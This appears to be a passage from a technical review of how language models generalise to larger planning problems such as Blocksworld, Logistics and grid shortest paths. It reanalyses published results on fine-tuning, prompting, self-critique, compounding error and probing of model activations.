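Here N is the number of test problems, yᵢ is the planner's optimal plan for problem i, ŷᵢ is the model's plan, and |A| is the number of actions in the domain. H is the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two sequences differ. An error of 0.5 or less counts as strong generalisation.

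In this example, four blocks, A, B, C and D, all start on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and C on D. The comparison table shows the planner's plan and two other plans.

| Step | Planner's plan | Same towers, other order | Plan with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pick-up A | pick-up C | pick-up A |
| 2 | stack A B | stack C D | stack A B |
| 3 | pick-up C | pick-up A | pick-up C |
| 4 | stack C D | stack A B | stack C B |
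| Differences | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Error, with \|A\| = 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Valid? | Yes | Yes | No |

The plan that builds the towers in the other order is valid and just as short, but it gets an error of 1. The plan with a mistake is invalid because it tries to put C on B while A is already on B, yet its error of 0.25 is well within the limit for strong generalisation.

This flaw affects the published results. With the symbol table, 97.52% of CodeT5's plans in the easy domains were valid, but its error was 0.15. If a plan's error cannot exceed 1, the invalid plans account for at most 0.025 of that. The rest, about four-fifths of the error, must come from valid plans that differed from the planner's.

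The definition is also unclear. In the four-block problem, |A| could mean the four kinds of action or the 32 combinations of an action with particular blocks. A six-action plan with every action wrong would score 1.5 on the first reading and about 0.19 on the second, but the paper gives an error of exactly 1 for complete failure in the unseen domains. The calculation may have divided by the length of the plan or capped the error at 1. The definition also lacks the rule that Hamming distance needs for plans of different lengths.

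The errors of 0.69 for CodeT5 and 1 for code-davinci on longer plans are therefore hard to interpret, and the success rates are better evidence. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) avoids this problem by checking plans with VAL instead of comparing them with a reference. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* still compares plans, but has a planner generate several reference plans and uses the one most similar to the model's. Two reference plans would cover both orders in the four-block example, but longer problems can have far more valid plans than any such list contains.

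## Gemini on Blocksworld and Logistics: from small instances to large ones

Pallagani and colleagues used only thirty problems to test CodeT5 on unfamiliar plan lengths. In 2024, Bohnet and colleagues ran a much larger test of the same kind on Google's Gemini models. They kept the rules and action names fixed and changed only the number of blocks or packages. They used the same sets of instances for fine-tuning and in-context learning, so the two can be compared directly.

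### The sets and the models

The Blocksworld instances come in three sets, with 28,386 instances of 3–7 blocks, 3,995 of 8–9 blocks and 4,160 of 8–20 blocks. The first figure probably includes the validation instances. The Logistics instances come in two sets of 13,483 each, one with 1–2 packages and the other with 3–5. The team fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 S, a much smaller model than the ones they mainly prompted. They trained each version on optimal plans for 5,000 steps, kept the checkpoint that did best on the validation instances, and tested it on 500 instances.

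The in-context learning experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.0 S, with one or 70 solved examples in the prompt for Blocksworld and one or 30 for Logistics. The prompts did not include the rules.

The table gives the percentage of valid plans. "Small" means 3–7 blocks or 1–2 packages, and "large" means 8–9 blocks or 3–5 packages. The training instances or prompt examples come from the set before the arrow, and the test instances come from the set after it.

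| Model and method | Small → small | Small → large | Large → small | Large → large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocksworld** | | | | |
| 1.5 Flash, 1 example | 26.4 | 13.7 | 32.9 | 12.3 |
| 1.5 Flash, 70 examples | 35.7 | 23.3 | 27.6 | 11.0 |
| 1.5 Pro, 1 example | 40.0 | 25.6 | 39.0 | 20.3 |
| 1.5 Pro, 70 examples | 46.3 | 36.3 | 38.3 | 18.4 |
| 1.0 S, 70 examples | 12.4 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 1.0 S, fine-tuned | 96.3 | 81.6 | 96.0 | 92.6 |
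| **Logistics** | | | | |
| 1.5 Flash, 1 example | 18.3 | 1.4 | 26.7 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 Flash, 30 examples | 12.7 | 1.7 | 19.7 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 Pro, 1 example | 35.3 | 9.0 | 57.6 | 7.0 |
| 1.5 Pro, 30 examples | 56.4 | 11.3 | 62.7 | 8.0 |
| 1.0 S, 30 examples | 10.0 | 0.3 | 8.0 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 S, fine-tuned | 99.8 | 10.8 | 98.0 | 63.4 |

The prompted scores seem to come from about 300 test instances, not 500, since the lowest nonzero score, 0.331%, corresponds to one success in 302. Differences of two or three points between prompted models therefore mean little.

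### More examples in the prompt

The team also tried much longer prompts, with up to 400 examples, on instances of the same kind as the examples. The benefit depended on the model and the domain. On Blocksworld, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 35% of instances with one example and about 48% with 40, then levelled off or got worse. GPT-4 Turbo started near zero and was still improving at 200 examples, where it reached 43%. On Logistics, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept improving as the prompt grew, while GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash got slightly worse. The best result was 77%, which Gemini 1.5 Pro reached with 400 examples on Mini-Grid, a domain in which a robot collects keys and unlocks doors to reach a particular cell.

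None of this brought prompting close to fine-tuning on Blocksworld. At best, prompting solved about half the instances with 3–7 blocks, while the fine-tuned model solved nearly all of them. The comparison is uneven because the fine-tuned model learned from several hundred times as many instances.

### How much of the fall is due to difficulty?

The model fine-tuned on 3–7 blocks solved 96.3% of new instances of those sizes but only 34.2% of instances with 8–20 blocks. Part of this 62-point fall is due to the greater difficulty of large instances rather than poor generalisation. Even the model fine-tuned on 8–20 blocks solved only 67.0% of new instances in that range.

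We can separate the two effects with a simple calculation, which the paper doesn't make but for which it supplies the numbers. Let A(X → Y) be the success rate of a model that learned from set X on test instances from set Y, with S for small and L for large. Then

A(S → S) − A(S → L) = [A(S → S) − A(L → L)] + [A(L → L) − A(S → L)].

The first bracket is the part of the drop that remains when the model trains on the sizes it is tested on, so it measures difficulty. The second is the additional drop from training on different sizes, so it measures the effect of the shift.

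| Fine-tuned on small, tested on | Total fall | Due to difficulty | Due to shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 blocks | 14.7 | 3.7 | 11.0 |
| 8–20 blocks | 62.1 | 29.3 | 32.8 |
| 3–5 packages | 89.0 | 36.4 | 52.6 |

On 8–9 blocks, the model trained on smaller instances did nearly as well as the one trained on the sizes being tested (81.6% against 92.6%). It solved about half as many problems as that model on 8–20 blocks, and about a sixth as many on Logistics. Fine-tuning on small instances therefore helps with slightly larger ones, but the benefit shrinks quickly as the gap in size grows. Size gaps are only loosely comparable between the two domains, because an extra package may change a problem more than an extra block does.

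The split between the two columns is rough. In Blocksworld, the 3–7 set was nearly seven times as large as the 8–20 set. If the 8–20 set had been as large, the second model would probably have scored above 67.0%, making the effect of difficulty look smaller and the effect of shift look larger. The Logistics sets were equal in size, so their figures don't have this problem.

The 96.3% is also inflated, because many of the test problems with 3–7 blocks were probably relabelled training problems, and this too exaggerates the effect of difficulty. The 92.6% on 8–9 blocks is much better evidence that fine-tuning taught the model something general, because almost none of those test problems can have been relabelled copies. There are nearly four million different problems with eight blocks, even when problems that differ only in block names are counted as one, and the model had seen fewer than four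 thousand instances with eight or nine blocks.

Moving to larger instances probably changes the block names as well as the number of blocks. The paper's sample instances number their blocks from b1 upwards, so a model fine-tuned on 3–7 blocks presumably never saw b8 or b15 in its training plans. Names outside the training set badly hurt CodeT5's performance, and they may also explain some of Gemini's drop. The effect is probably milder for Gemini, because b8 looks a lot like b7 and Gemini's pretraining was far broader than CodeT5's. Drawing the names in the small training instances at random from b1 to b20 could test this.

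The choice of checkpoint may matter as well. The validation instances probably came from the same size range as the training instances. If so, the team kept the weights that did best at familiar sizes, which may not be those that generalise best. Success at familiar sizes can be a very poor guide to success at larger ones. Emami and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 on short random sequences of legal moves, with the final state of each sequence as the goal. These versions reached the goal in 97% of new problems with three to five blocks, and in none with six or more.

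### Shift works differently in a prompt

With in-context learning, Gemini 1.5 Pro oddly did better on large Blocksworld instances when given small examples than when given large ones. With 70 examples, it solved 46.3% of small instances from small examples, 18.4% of large instances from large examples, and 36.3% of large instances from small examples. The same calculation therefore attributes 27.9 points to difficulty and minus 17.9 to shift.

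"Out-of-distribution" therefore means something different for fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights towards plans of a certain size, so the model does worse when the size changes. Prompting with a few dozen examples does not change the weights, and the examples' sizes seem to matter less than whether the model can use them. The prompted model does worse on large instances mostly because they are harder. From small to large Blocksworld instances, Gemini 1.5 Pro prompted with small examples lost 10 points and the fine-tuned model lost 14.7, though the fine-tuned model still scored much higher.

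### Does fine-tuning always win?

Bohnet and colleagues draw three conclusions from their tables. The first is that fine-tuning consistently beats in-context learning in both domains, even with a smaller model. This is clearly true in Blocksworld, where the fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 S scored at least 81.6% in every combination of small and large instances, while the best prompted score was 46.3%.

Logistics has an exception, in the case that matters most for generalisation. Gemini 1.0 S, fine-tuned on thousands of instances with one or two packages, solved 10.8% of the instances with three to five. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 11.3% of them after reading 30 small examples. The half-point difference is well within chance, so fine-tuning showed no advantage here despite using far more examples.

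The tie is between two different models, so it doesn't show that the methods are equally effective. With the same 30 examples in its prompt, Gemini 1.0 S solved only 0.3% of the large instances, so fine-tuning did improve that model. The tables contain no fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, so they can't show whether fine-tuning on small instances helps a stronger model with large ones. They support only the narrower conclusion that, for a given model, fine-tuning gave better results than prompting throughout, and that a better model with a short prompt could make up the difference where the shift was large.

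### Easy and hard examples

The second conclusion is that small, easy examples usually prepare a prompted model better for hard instances than large, hard examples do. Small examples gave better results in all eight comparisons for the two Gemini 1.5 models (two models, two prompt lengths, two domains). The only two large gaps were in Blocksworld with 70 examples, where Pro scored 36.3% with small examples and 18.4% with large ones, and Flash scored 23.3% and 11.0%. The gaps were at most about five points with a single example, and at most about three in Logistics. The evidence is therefore solid for long Blocksworld prompts but only suggestive elsewhere.

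Extra examples helped with large Blocksworld instances only when the examples were small. Going from one to 70 small examples raised Pro's score from 25.6% to 36.3%, while going from one to 70 large ones lowered it from 20.3% to 18.4%. Seventy large examples may be more text than the model could use, since an example with nine blocks is longer than one with four, and Pro's scores had already stopped improving at about 40 examples in the test with 3–7 blocks. A fair test would match the prompts by length instead of by number of examples, and it might give a different result.

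The paper's closing section describes this finding as the effectiveness of "curriculum learning", which normally means training on easy material before hard material. Each prompt in the comparison drew on only one of the two sets, so the experiments don't test that order. The recommendation to balance easy and hard examples is sensible, but the experiments don't test it either.

The third conclusion is that learning only from hard examples doesn't always help with easy instances. This is true of prompting in Blocksworld, where large examples worked less well than small ones on small instances in most cases. In Logistics, however, the Gemini 1.5 models did better on small instances when given large examples. Pro solved 57.6% of small instances with one large example and 35.3% with one small example. With 30 examples, the scores were closer, at 62.7% with large examples and 56.4% with small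 ones.

The missing rules may explain this. Moving one package within a city requires a truck but no aeroplane, so an easy example can omit three of the six Logistics actions. A model that has to infer the actions from one example is better off with a large example that uses all six. Thirty small examples will together cover every action, which would explain the narrower gap. Blocksworld has only four actions, and a small instance often needs all of them.

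Fine-tuning on hard instances, however, worked very well for easy ones. The model trained on 8–20 blocks solved 98.3% of the instances with 3–7 blocks, slightly more than the model trained on 3–7 blocks, using about a seventh as many training instances. Training on 8–9 blocks gave 96.0%, and training on 3–5 packages gave 98.0% on instances with one or two. The paper's warning about hard examples therefore shouldn't discourage anyone from fine-tuning on them. If the planner can solve large instances at all, a few thousand of them seem to be better training data than many thousands of small ones.

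### How the plans failed

For Logistics, the paper gives exact counts of what went wrong, which a success rate doesn't show. The two fine-tuned models were tested on 500 instances with 3–5 packages.

| Outcome | Trained on 3–5 packages | Trained on 1–2 packages |
|---|---|---|
| Valid plan | 317 | 54 |
| Action with a false precondition | 57 | 180 |
| Legal plan that misses the goal | 125 | 237 |
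| Action that the domain doesn't contain | 1 | 29 |

The most common failure for both models was a legal plan that didn't deliver every package. This would be surprising from a model that hadn't learned the rules. The model trained on one or two packages may often have delivered a couple and stopped, because every plan in its training data ended at that point. Counting the packages delivered in those 237 plans would show whether it did.

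The shift roughly tripled the number of plans with an illegal action, from 57 to 180. Invented actions rose from one to 29. That is still only about 6% of the failures, but the increase is interesting because Logistics has the same six actions however many packages there are. The team found no invented actions in Blocksworld.

For Blocksworld, the paper plots the failures but doesn't list counts. Success fell steadily as the number of blocks rose from 8 to 20. When the model had trained on 3–7 blocks, most of the illegal actions came early in the plan. Bohnet and colleagues take this as a sign that an unfamiliar, difficult instance overwhelms the model from the start.

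That may be right, but a constant error rate would also produce many early failures. A validator records only the first illegal action, so a plan can fail at step 25 only if its first 24 steps were legal. Suppose a model has a 3.5% chance of an illegal action at each of thirty steps. About 34% of its plans will be legal throughout, close to the observed success rate, and about half of the failures will fall within the first eleven steps. To show that the start of a plan is especially hard, one would have to divide the number of failures at each step by the number of plans still legal at that point.

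The failure analysis also found that failures on "stack" and "unstack" never occurred at the same step number, which has a simpler explanation than the one the paper gives. The team concluded that the model had learned a correlation between step numbers and actions, and they count this among the failures caused by biases in the training data.

But the rules of Blocksworld force this correlation. The hand starts empty and holds one block at a time, so every legal plan takes a block (pick-up or unstack) at odd-numbered steps and places one (put-down or stack) at even-numbered steps. A model that follows this pattern has learned something true about the domain, and no change to the training data could or should remove the pattern.

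### Choosing the examples

The prompts in the 2024 tests used randomly selected examples. In *Improving Large Language Model Planning with Action Sequence Similarity*, Zhao, Sedghi and colleagues (2025) instead chose examples to suit each test instance. Their team included several researchers from the 2024 tests and also used Gemini 1.5 Pro.

They treat two problems as similar if their plans are similar, even when the descriptions look different. They reduce each plan to its sequence of action names, ignoring the objects, and find the longest unbroken run of actions that the two plans share. The similarity is the square of that run's length divided by the product of the two plans' lengths. For example, the six-action plan from the three-block instance (unstack, put-down, pick-up, stack, pick-up, stack) shares a run of four actions with a plan that consists of its last four actions, so their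 similarity is 4² / (6 × 4), or about 0.67.

The plan for a new instance isn't known in advance, so the method starts with a guess:

1. The model writes a first plan from randomly chosen examples.
2. A program ranks all the available examples by how similar their plans are to this first plan.
3. It groups the best ones and takes only a few from each group, so that the prompt doesn't fill up with near-duplicates.
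4. The model writes a new plan from the chosen examples.

The model's first plan is often wrong, but it can still contain the right kind of moves, which is enough to find useful examples. Matching descriptions instead was a poor way to choose them. In Blocksworld, examples whose text resembled the test instance worked worse than random ones.

Choosing examples this way, from only 3–7 block problems, raised the success rate on 8–20 block problems by an average of 23.3 points over random examples. On 3–7 block problems, the gain was 16.3 points. With random examples, the model solved no problems at some sizes, such as 16 and 19 blocks.

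In the 2024 results, part of the weakness of in-context learning on large instances therefore came from the choice of small examples, not from their size. The gain of 23.3 points also means that the prompted model solved at least 23.3% of the large instances. The fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 S had solved 34.2% in the same size range, so the gap between prompting and fine-tuning on large instances may be much smaller than the 2024 tables suggest. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models and possibly different test instances.

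### Correcting single steps

A whole plan may not be the best kind of example. It shows that a sequence of actions works but leaves the reader to infer why each action was allowed. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026) replaces whole plans with corrections of single steps.

Their prompt outlines a program whose functions have descriptions but no code, and the model has to predict what the program would print. One function, for instance, lists the legal moves from a given cell of a maze. The researchers run the model on a training problem, and a simulator finds the first illegal move. They then add a short example with the right answer to the description of the relevant function. If the model moved east from cell (3,4) into a wall, the new example lists north, south and west as the legal moves from that cell. In the mazes, they also add an example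 when the model makes a legal move that isn't on a shortest path. The corrections accumulate over a few dozen training problems, after which the prompt stays fixed and the model solves test problems without outside help.

On a simple 8×8 grid with two rooms, DeepSeek V3 solved 89% of test problems when given about 2,000 characters of corrections, but 9% when given 20,000 characters of complete solutions to similar problems.

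The generalisation test put corrections from 10×10 mazes in the prompt for 15×15 mazes. The model solved 9% of 100 larger mazes without corrections, 18% with corrections from 30 training problems, 31% with 60 and 49% with 120. Many cells in a 15×15 maze have coordinates that never occur in a 10×10 one, so the model can't have looked up answers for them in the corrections. Kumar and Cohen suggest that the corrections teach types of constraint, such as what follows when walls block two sides of a cell.

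It is hard to say how much the change of size reduced the success rate. The paper compares the 49% with a success rate of 57% on the original 10×10 mazes, but elsewhere it reports that success on those mazes peaked below 40%. The 10×10 figures in the comparison also seem to mix prompts that included a drawing of the maze with prompts that didn't. The rise from 9% to 49% is the more useful result because it doesn't depend on the 10×10 figures.

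The evidence for Blocksworld is weaker. Corrections from 60 training problems raised DeepSeek V3's score from 48% to 66%, while with complete solutions it scored 32%. But every instance had five blocks, so larger ones weren't tested, and the prompt with corrections also outlined a general method for solving Blocksworld. Generalising to a different size may be unusually easy in mazes, because whether a move is legal depends only on the walls around one cell, however large the maze is. In Blocksworld and Logistics, the model has to keep track of more moving objects as instances grow.

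The experiment gives a reason not to treat the 2024 results as the limit of what prompting can achieve. In those results, seventy complete plans of the right size did no better than one, but complete plans convey preconditions inefficiently. This form of in-context learning requires a simulator that can find and correct errors during the training phase, so it has some of the overheads of fine-tuning.

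### Letting the model check its own plan

In all the 2024 Blocksworld and Logistics tests, the model had one attempt at each plan. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro up to ten chances to find and correct its own mistakes. The team again overlaps with the earlier one, and it used models from October 2024.

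The model first writes a plan from 16 examples and the domain file. A second prompt has the same model go through the plan action by action, stating each action's preconditions, checking whether they hold, and writing out the resulting state. If the model labels the plan wrong, the plan and the criticism go into the next prompt, and the model writes a new plan. The validator VAL scores only the final plan. For comparison, the team ran a version in which VAL supplied the feedback instead of the model.

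| Test instances | First plan | After self-critique | With validator feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Logistics, up to 2 packages | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Logistics, up to 8 packages | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |

The gains depended on the step-by-step check. On a validation set with 3–7 blocks, the full instructions raised the model's score from about 56% to 79.5%. Removing the domain file lowered the final score to 74.4%, and also removing the three numbered steps lowered it to 64.0%. A bare request to verify the plan gave 57.5%, hardly better than no check. Most of the remaining mistakes were wrong plans that the model had accepted as correct.

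These experiments don't test a change of size, because the examples for each set came from that set's own training data. They do change the comparison between fine-tuning and prompting on familiar sizes. In 2024, the fine-tuned model scored 99.8% on small Logistics instances, while the best prompt with examples from the same set scored 56.4%. With self-critique, the prompted model reached 93.2% on a similar set, so much of the earlier gap came from allowing it only one unchecked attempt. The fine-tuned model also had only one attempt and might have improved with self-critique too.

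The domain file in the prompt probably helped as well. With it, the success rate in Logistics stopped improving after two examples. In 2024, without the file, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept improving with more examples. Some of the examples in those earlier prompts may only have made up for unstated rules.

Large instances benefited least. With up to eight packages, self-critique brought the success rate to 32.8%, and replacing the model's judgement with a validator's added only six points. Gemini 1.5 Pro still failed on most of these instances after ten rounds of accurate feedback, so its main difficulty there was writing a good plan rather than recognising a bad one.

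## Controlled tests of why larger instances fail

Gemini's success rate fell on larger instances partly because they are harder and partly because the model had learned from smaller ones. Neither reason explains what goes wrong while a model writes a long plan. Several teams have investigated this in smaller models, where they could control the training data and sometimes inspect the network.

### Compounding error

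The simplest explanation is that a longer plan gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right independently with probability p, it gets all t steps right with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, a 20-step plan succeeds about 82% of the time, a 40-step plan 67% and a 60-step plan 55%, even though the model is as reliable at step 60 as at step 1.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to show that the success rate falls to a given level s after ln s / ln p steps, where p is the model's accuracy per step. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the plan a model can complete half the time ten times as long, from about 69 steps to about 693.

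The formula assumes that p stays constant and that a single mistake ruins the task. The second assumption fits an illegal action, but it fits a legal detour less well because later actions can make up for the detour.

Comparing success rates at different plan lengths can test whether the per-step success rate, p, is constant. If p is constant, the success rate at 60 steps should be the cube of the rate at 20. A model that succeeds 82% of the time at 20 steps and 30% at 60 must have become less reliable, because these rates correspond to about 99% and 98% per step. A milder fall is harder to interpret because some instances may be easy at any length, which makes the average drop more slowly than the formula predicts and can hide a decline in p.

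Sinha and colleagues found such a decline in a task that involves no planning. The prompt lists words and gives a number for each. Each turn names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

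The researchers then edited the model's earlier answers. When they corrected all of them, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the text alone did some harm. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further. Very large models nearly overcame the effect of length but not the effect of earlier mistakes. Earlier mistakes did not affect models trained to reason in writing before they answer.

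Only the effect of length applies directly to plans scored by a validator. A plan with an illegal action fails, so further mistakes can't lower its score. Legal but pointless moves might still lead to more pointless moves.

### Shortest paths: new maps and longer routes

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, tested new surroundings and longer plans separately. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch, first on ten million random walks over several grid maps and then on shortest paths on one of those maps, which had 2,000 points and many blocked connections. The training routes had at most 20 steps. Each question named a start and an end point, and the answer was a list of compass directions, such as E S E E. An answer counted as correct only if no shorter route existed.

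The test maps had different points, layouts and sizes, but the model had seen random walks on them. After this first stage of training, it could move around every map without an illegal step, though it found no shortest paths. An earlier abstract of the study, *Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving*, compares the test to learning to walk shortest paths in New York and then receiving a map of Paris. The model, however, received no map of the new place and had instead seen random walks through it.

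On these maps, the model solved more than 90% of problems within the training length. It had learned what each new name referred to before the test, unlike CodeT5, which did badly with unfamiliar object names. The result therefore shows that a model can apply a skill learned in one place to another place it knows, but not that it can plan in places it has never encountered.

The model did worse on longer routes, on both the training map and new maps. To find out why, the team split each long route into two halves of familiar length and gave the model each half as a separate problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

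| Length of full route | One half | Both halves | Full route | Full route, if both halves were solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 steps | 92.0 | 84.6 | 77.4 | 81.1 |
| 31–40 steps | 89.3 | 79.6 | 53.0 | 58.9 |

The success rate for both halves is almost exactly the square of the rate for one half, as compounding predicts. If the model could always join the halves, it would solve about 80% of the routes with 31–40 steps, but it solved 53%. Compounding therefore explains part of the failure, but most of the drop between the two groups has another cause.

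Tong and colleagues call this cause "recursive instability", meaning that the model can't reliably keep applying a rule it has learned. The name describes the drop but doesn't quite explain it. Their data suggest a more specific explanation, that the model may find its way by reducing its distance to the end point and fail when that distance is longer than any in training. They trained a probe, a small separate network that reads the model's internal activity, to estimate the remaining distance. On routes of up to 20 steps, it picked the right one of ten distance bands up to 86% of the time. If the model does rely on this distance, a destination 35 steps away is a problem from the first move, because no training route started so far from its end. Alternatively, errors may begin only after step 20. Counting the wrong turns at each step would help to decide between the two.

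### What improved the routes

Success on new maps depended heavily on the choice of training data. With a small training set, the model solved 94% of problems when every training route joined a different pair of points, but 82% when the set had fewer pairs and 32 routes for each. Including more of the map in training also helped. Success on new maps reached 91% when 32% of the points appeared in training, but never rose above 29% when only 4% did, however many destinations were paired with each start.

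None of these choices prevented the decline on routes longer than 20 steps. Adding routes of 32 or 34 steps, about 1% of the training data, did raise success at 30 steps to nearly 90%. Routes of 22 or 24 steps helped little even when they made up 12% of the data, and routes of 80 steps made the results worse. A 30-step route is within the training range once the data include 32-step routes, so the experiment shows that a few longer examples can extend that range, but not that the model learned to generalise beyond it.

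The team also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question and training makes the correct ones more likely. This was more stable than fine-tuning over many passes through the data, but it never beat the best fine-tuned model on new maps or longer routes. The questions came from the same training set, so training never rewarded longer routes, and doing so might still help.

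*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion from theory, that reinforcement learning does better than fine-tuning, mainly because the model explores. This is compatible with Tong and colleagues' result if their training data already covered the map so well that exploration added little. The theoretical paper also warns that a common form of reinforcement learning narrows the range of answers a model gives. Tong and colleagues saw signs of this when the shortest of ten answers sampled from the reinforcement-learned model only matched the fine-tuned model's single answer. Sampling raised both models' success rates, but the rates still fell steeply with length.

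Among the fine-tuned model's failures on routes of 40–50 steps, 45% reached the destination by a route that was too long, 49% never reached it, and 6% contained an illegal move. The model could follow roads almost perfectly on routes of this length, but it often chose the wrong ones.

### Looking inside fine-tuned planners

Following roads is simpler than tracking preconditions in Blocksworld. Emami and colleagues examined whether their fine-tuned Gemma 2 models had learned which actions are legal. They compared models trained on optimal plans, on random walks of two to five legal actions, and on random walks that never return to an earlier state.

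The first of the two tests uses linear probes. Each layer of a language model represents every piece of text it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and outputs yes or no depending on whether the total passes a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on examples with known answers. If such a simple formula can separate legal actions from illegal ones, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form.

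To get examples, the team let the model write a plan, cut it off at a random step and attached each possible next action. In the three-block instance, after "unstack A B", the legal continuations are "put-down A", "stack A B" and "stack A C", while "pick-up C" is illegal because the hand already holds A. From the middle layers onwards, the probes separated legal from illegal actions almost perfectly, whatever the training data.

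The second test uses the probabilities the model assigns to possible next actions. The model passes if every legal action is more probable than every illegal one. The table gives the percentage of test plans on which it passed. The Logistics domain here had aeroplanes but no trucks.

| Training data | Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80 | 82 |
| Random walks without returns | 36 | 33 |
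| Optimal plans | 9 | 4 |

A model trained on optimal plans may still have learned the rules despite this result. It gives nearly all the probability to one action and almost none to the others, legal or not, which is reasonable for a planner. A random walk can continue with any legal action, so a model trained on random walks has to spread its probability over all of them. The design of the second test therefore favours the model trained on random walks, and the probes are the fairer comparison.

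### Six to ten blocks

On the 261 larger problems, which came from PlanBench, the team also counted the plans in which every action was legal. The table shows the percentage of plans that reached the goal and, after the slash, the percentage that were legal.

| Blocks | Random walks | Random walks without returns | Optimal plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 / 72 | 53 / 53 | 59 / 64 |
| 7 | 0 / 60 | 28 / 30 | 31 / 40 |
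| 8 | 0 / 55 | 6 / 14 | 14 / 23 |
| 9 | 0 / 51 | 2 / 16 | 6 / 16 |
| 10 | 0 / 58 | 0 / 4 | 6 / 10 |

Compounding errors alone can't explain the last column. Suppose the model trained on optimal plans truly solves 99% of problems with three to five blocks, and a ten-block plan is five times as long as a typical training plan. Compounding would then lower its success rate to about 95%, but the actual rate with ten blocks was 6%. The score on small problems may overstate the model's ability, since many of them were probably relabelled copies of training problems, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

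The model trained on ordinary random walks never reached a goal, although more than half of its plans contained only legal actions. Linear probes on its activations could still separate legal from illegal actions, but its output probabilities no longer did so on the larger problems. The network therefore contained some information about the rules that had little influence on its output.

The random-walk model's high share of legal plans may reflect how short its plans were. If it stopped after about four actions, as in its training data, 58% legal plans with ten blocks would mean that about 87% of its actions were legal. If the model trained on optimal plans wrote twenty actions and 10% of its plans were legal, the figure would be about 89%. On these assumptions, the model trained on optimal plans was no worse at following the rules per action, but its longer plans gave it more chances to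 break them. Stopping early would also explain why the random-walk model reached no goals, since most goals with six or more blocks probably need more than five actions. Walks without returns lead further from the start, which may be why training on them worked much better.

The researchers probed only plans in which every action was legal, which leaves out many of the failures on large problems. They also didn't test whether the model uses the information that the probes found. That would require changing the relevant activations and checking whether the plan changes.

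### Knowing the rules and steering to the goal

Despite these limits, the results support a distinction between knowing which actions are allowed and choosing one that leads to the goal. At the start of the three-block instance, the hand can legally take A off B or pick up C. Only the first helps, because the goal requires C to be on B and A is in the way. A model can check that picking up C is legal from three facts about C and the hand, however many other blocks there are, but to see that this move does not help, it has to compare the current arrangement with the goal, and that comparison grows with the size of the instance.

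The clearest evidence comes from planners that can't choose illegal actions. Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues (2026), in *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models*, compared planners on problems larger than any in training, such as 9–17 blocks after training on 4–7. One was PlanGPT, a transformer that writes plans action by action. In one version, a program filtered out every illegal action before the model chose. In the ball-carrying domain Gripper, this filter raised success on familiar sizes from zero to 44%. PlanGPT solved none of the larger problems in any of four domains, with or without the filter.

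Gupta and colleagues' own method predicts what the next state should look like, and a program then picks the legal action whose result comes closest. The method solved 50% of the larger Blocksworld problems when state descriptions had the same form for any number of blocks, and none when they had a fixed slot for each block. Every action was legal in both versions, so the difference came entirely from which legal actions the predictions led the program to pick. The predictors were small and weren't language models, and the Blocksworld training set had only nine problems. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a large language model could do, but they do show that taking only legal actions isn't enough to solve larger problems.

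Checking a plan against the rules may also be easier to extend to longer plans. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under idealised training, transformers can learn to judge whether a finished plan is valid, even for plans that are longer and have more objects than those in training, provided that every effect of an action changes something. In Blocksworld, which meets this condition, a model can work out whether the hand is empty after 150 actions by counting how many actions filled it and how many emptied it. If an action can set a fact to true when it is already true, counting no longer works, and the model has to find the last action that changed the fact.

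Consistent with the theory, small transformers trained on plans of 11–100 actions judged plans of 101–200 actions accurately in domains that meet the condition, and were less accurate in versions of those domains that don't. Sarrof and colleagues caution that the result doesn't carry over to generating plans.

Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar contrast on small grids. They trained one GPT-2 model on random walks over 4×4 grids, and it predicted a legal next step 98.3% of the time on 5×5 grids. A second model, trained to write shortest paths, solved over 97% of familiar problems but only 42.2% on 5×5 grids and 17.4% on 6×6 grids. The scores aren't directly comparable, because a single step is easier than a whole path. But at 98.3% per step, eight steps in a row would all be legal 87% of the time, so an occasional illegal step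 wouldn't explain the second model's failures.

Models fail both by breaking the rules and by not reaching the goal. Most of the ten-block plans from Emami and colleagues' best model contained an illegal action. Some of Gemini's failed Logistics plans were illegal, and the others were legal but left packages undelivered. Reaching the goal isn't always hard, since a short routine solves Blocksworld problems of any size, but the models evidently didn't learn such a routine from examples of finished plans.

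### Larger instances are also longer texts

Emami and colleagues also trained models to write out the full state after every action, which might help because the model could read where each block is instead of keeping track of it. They left these models out of the test on larger problems because a failure could have come from either the additional blocks or the longer text. A state with ten blocks takes more text to describe than one with five, and the plan has more states, so the plans for six to ten blocks would have had about 2.5 times as many tokens as those in training.

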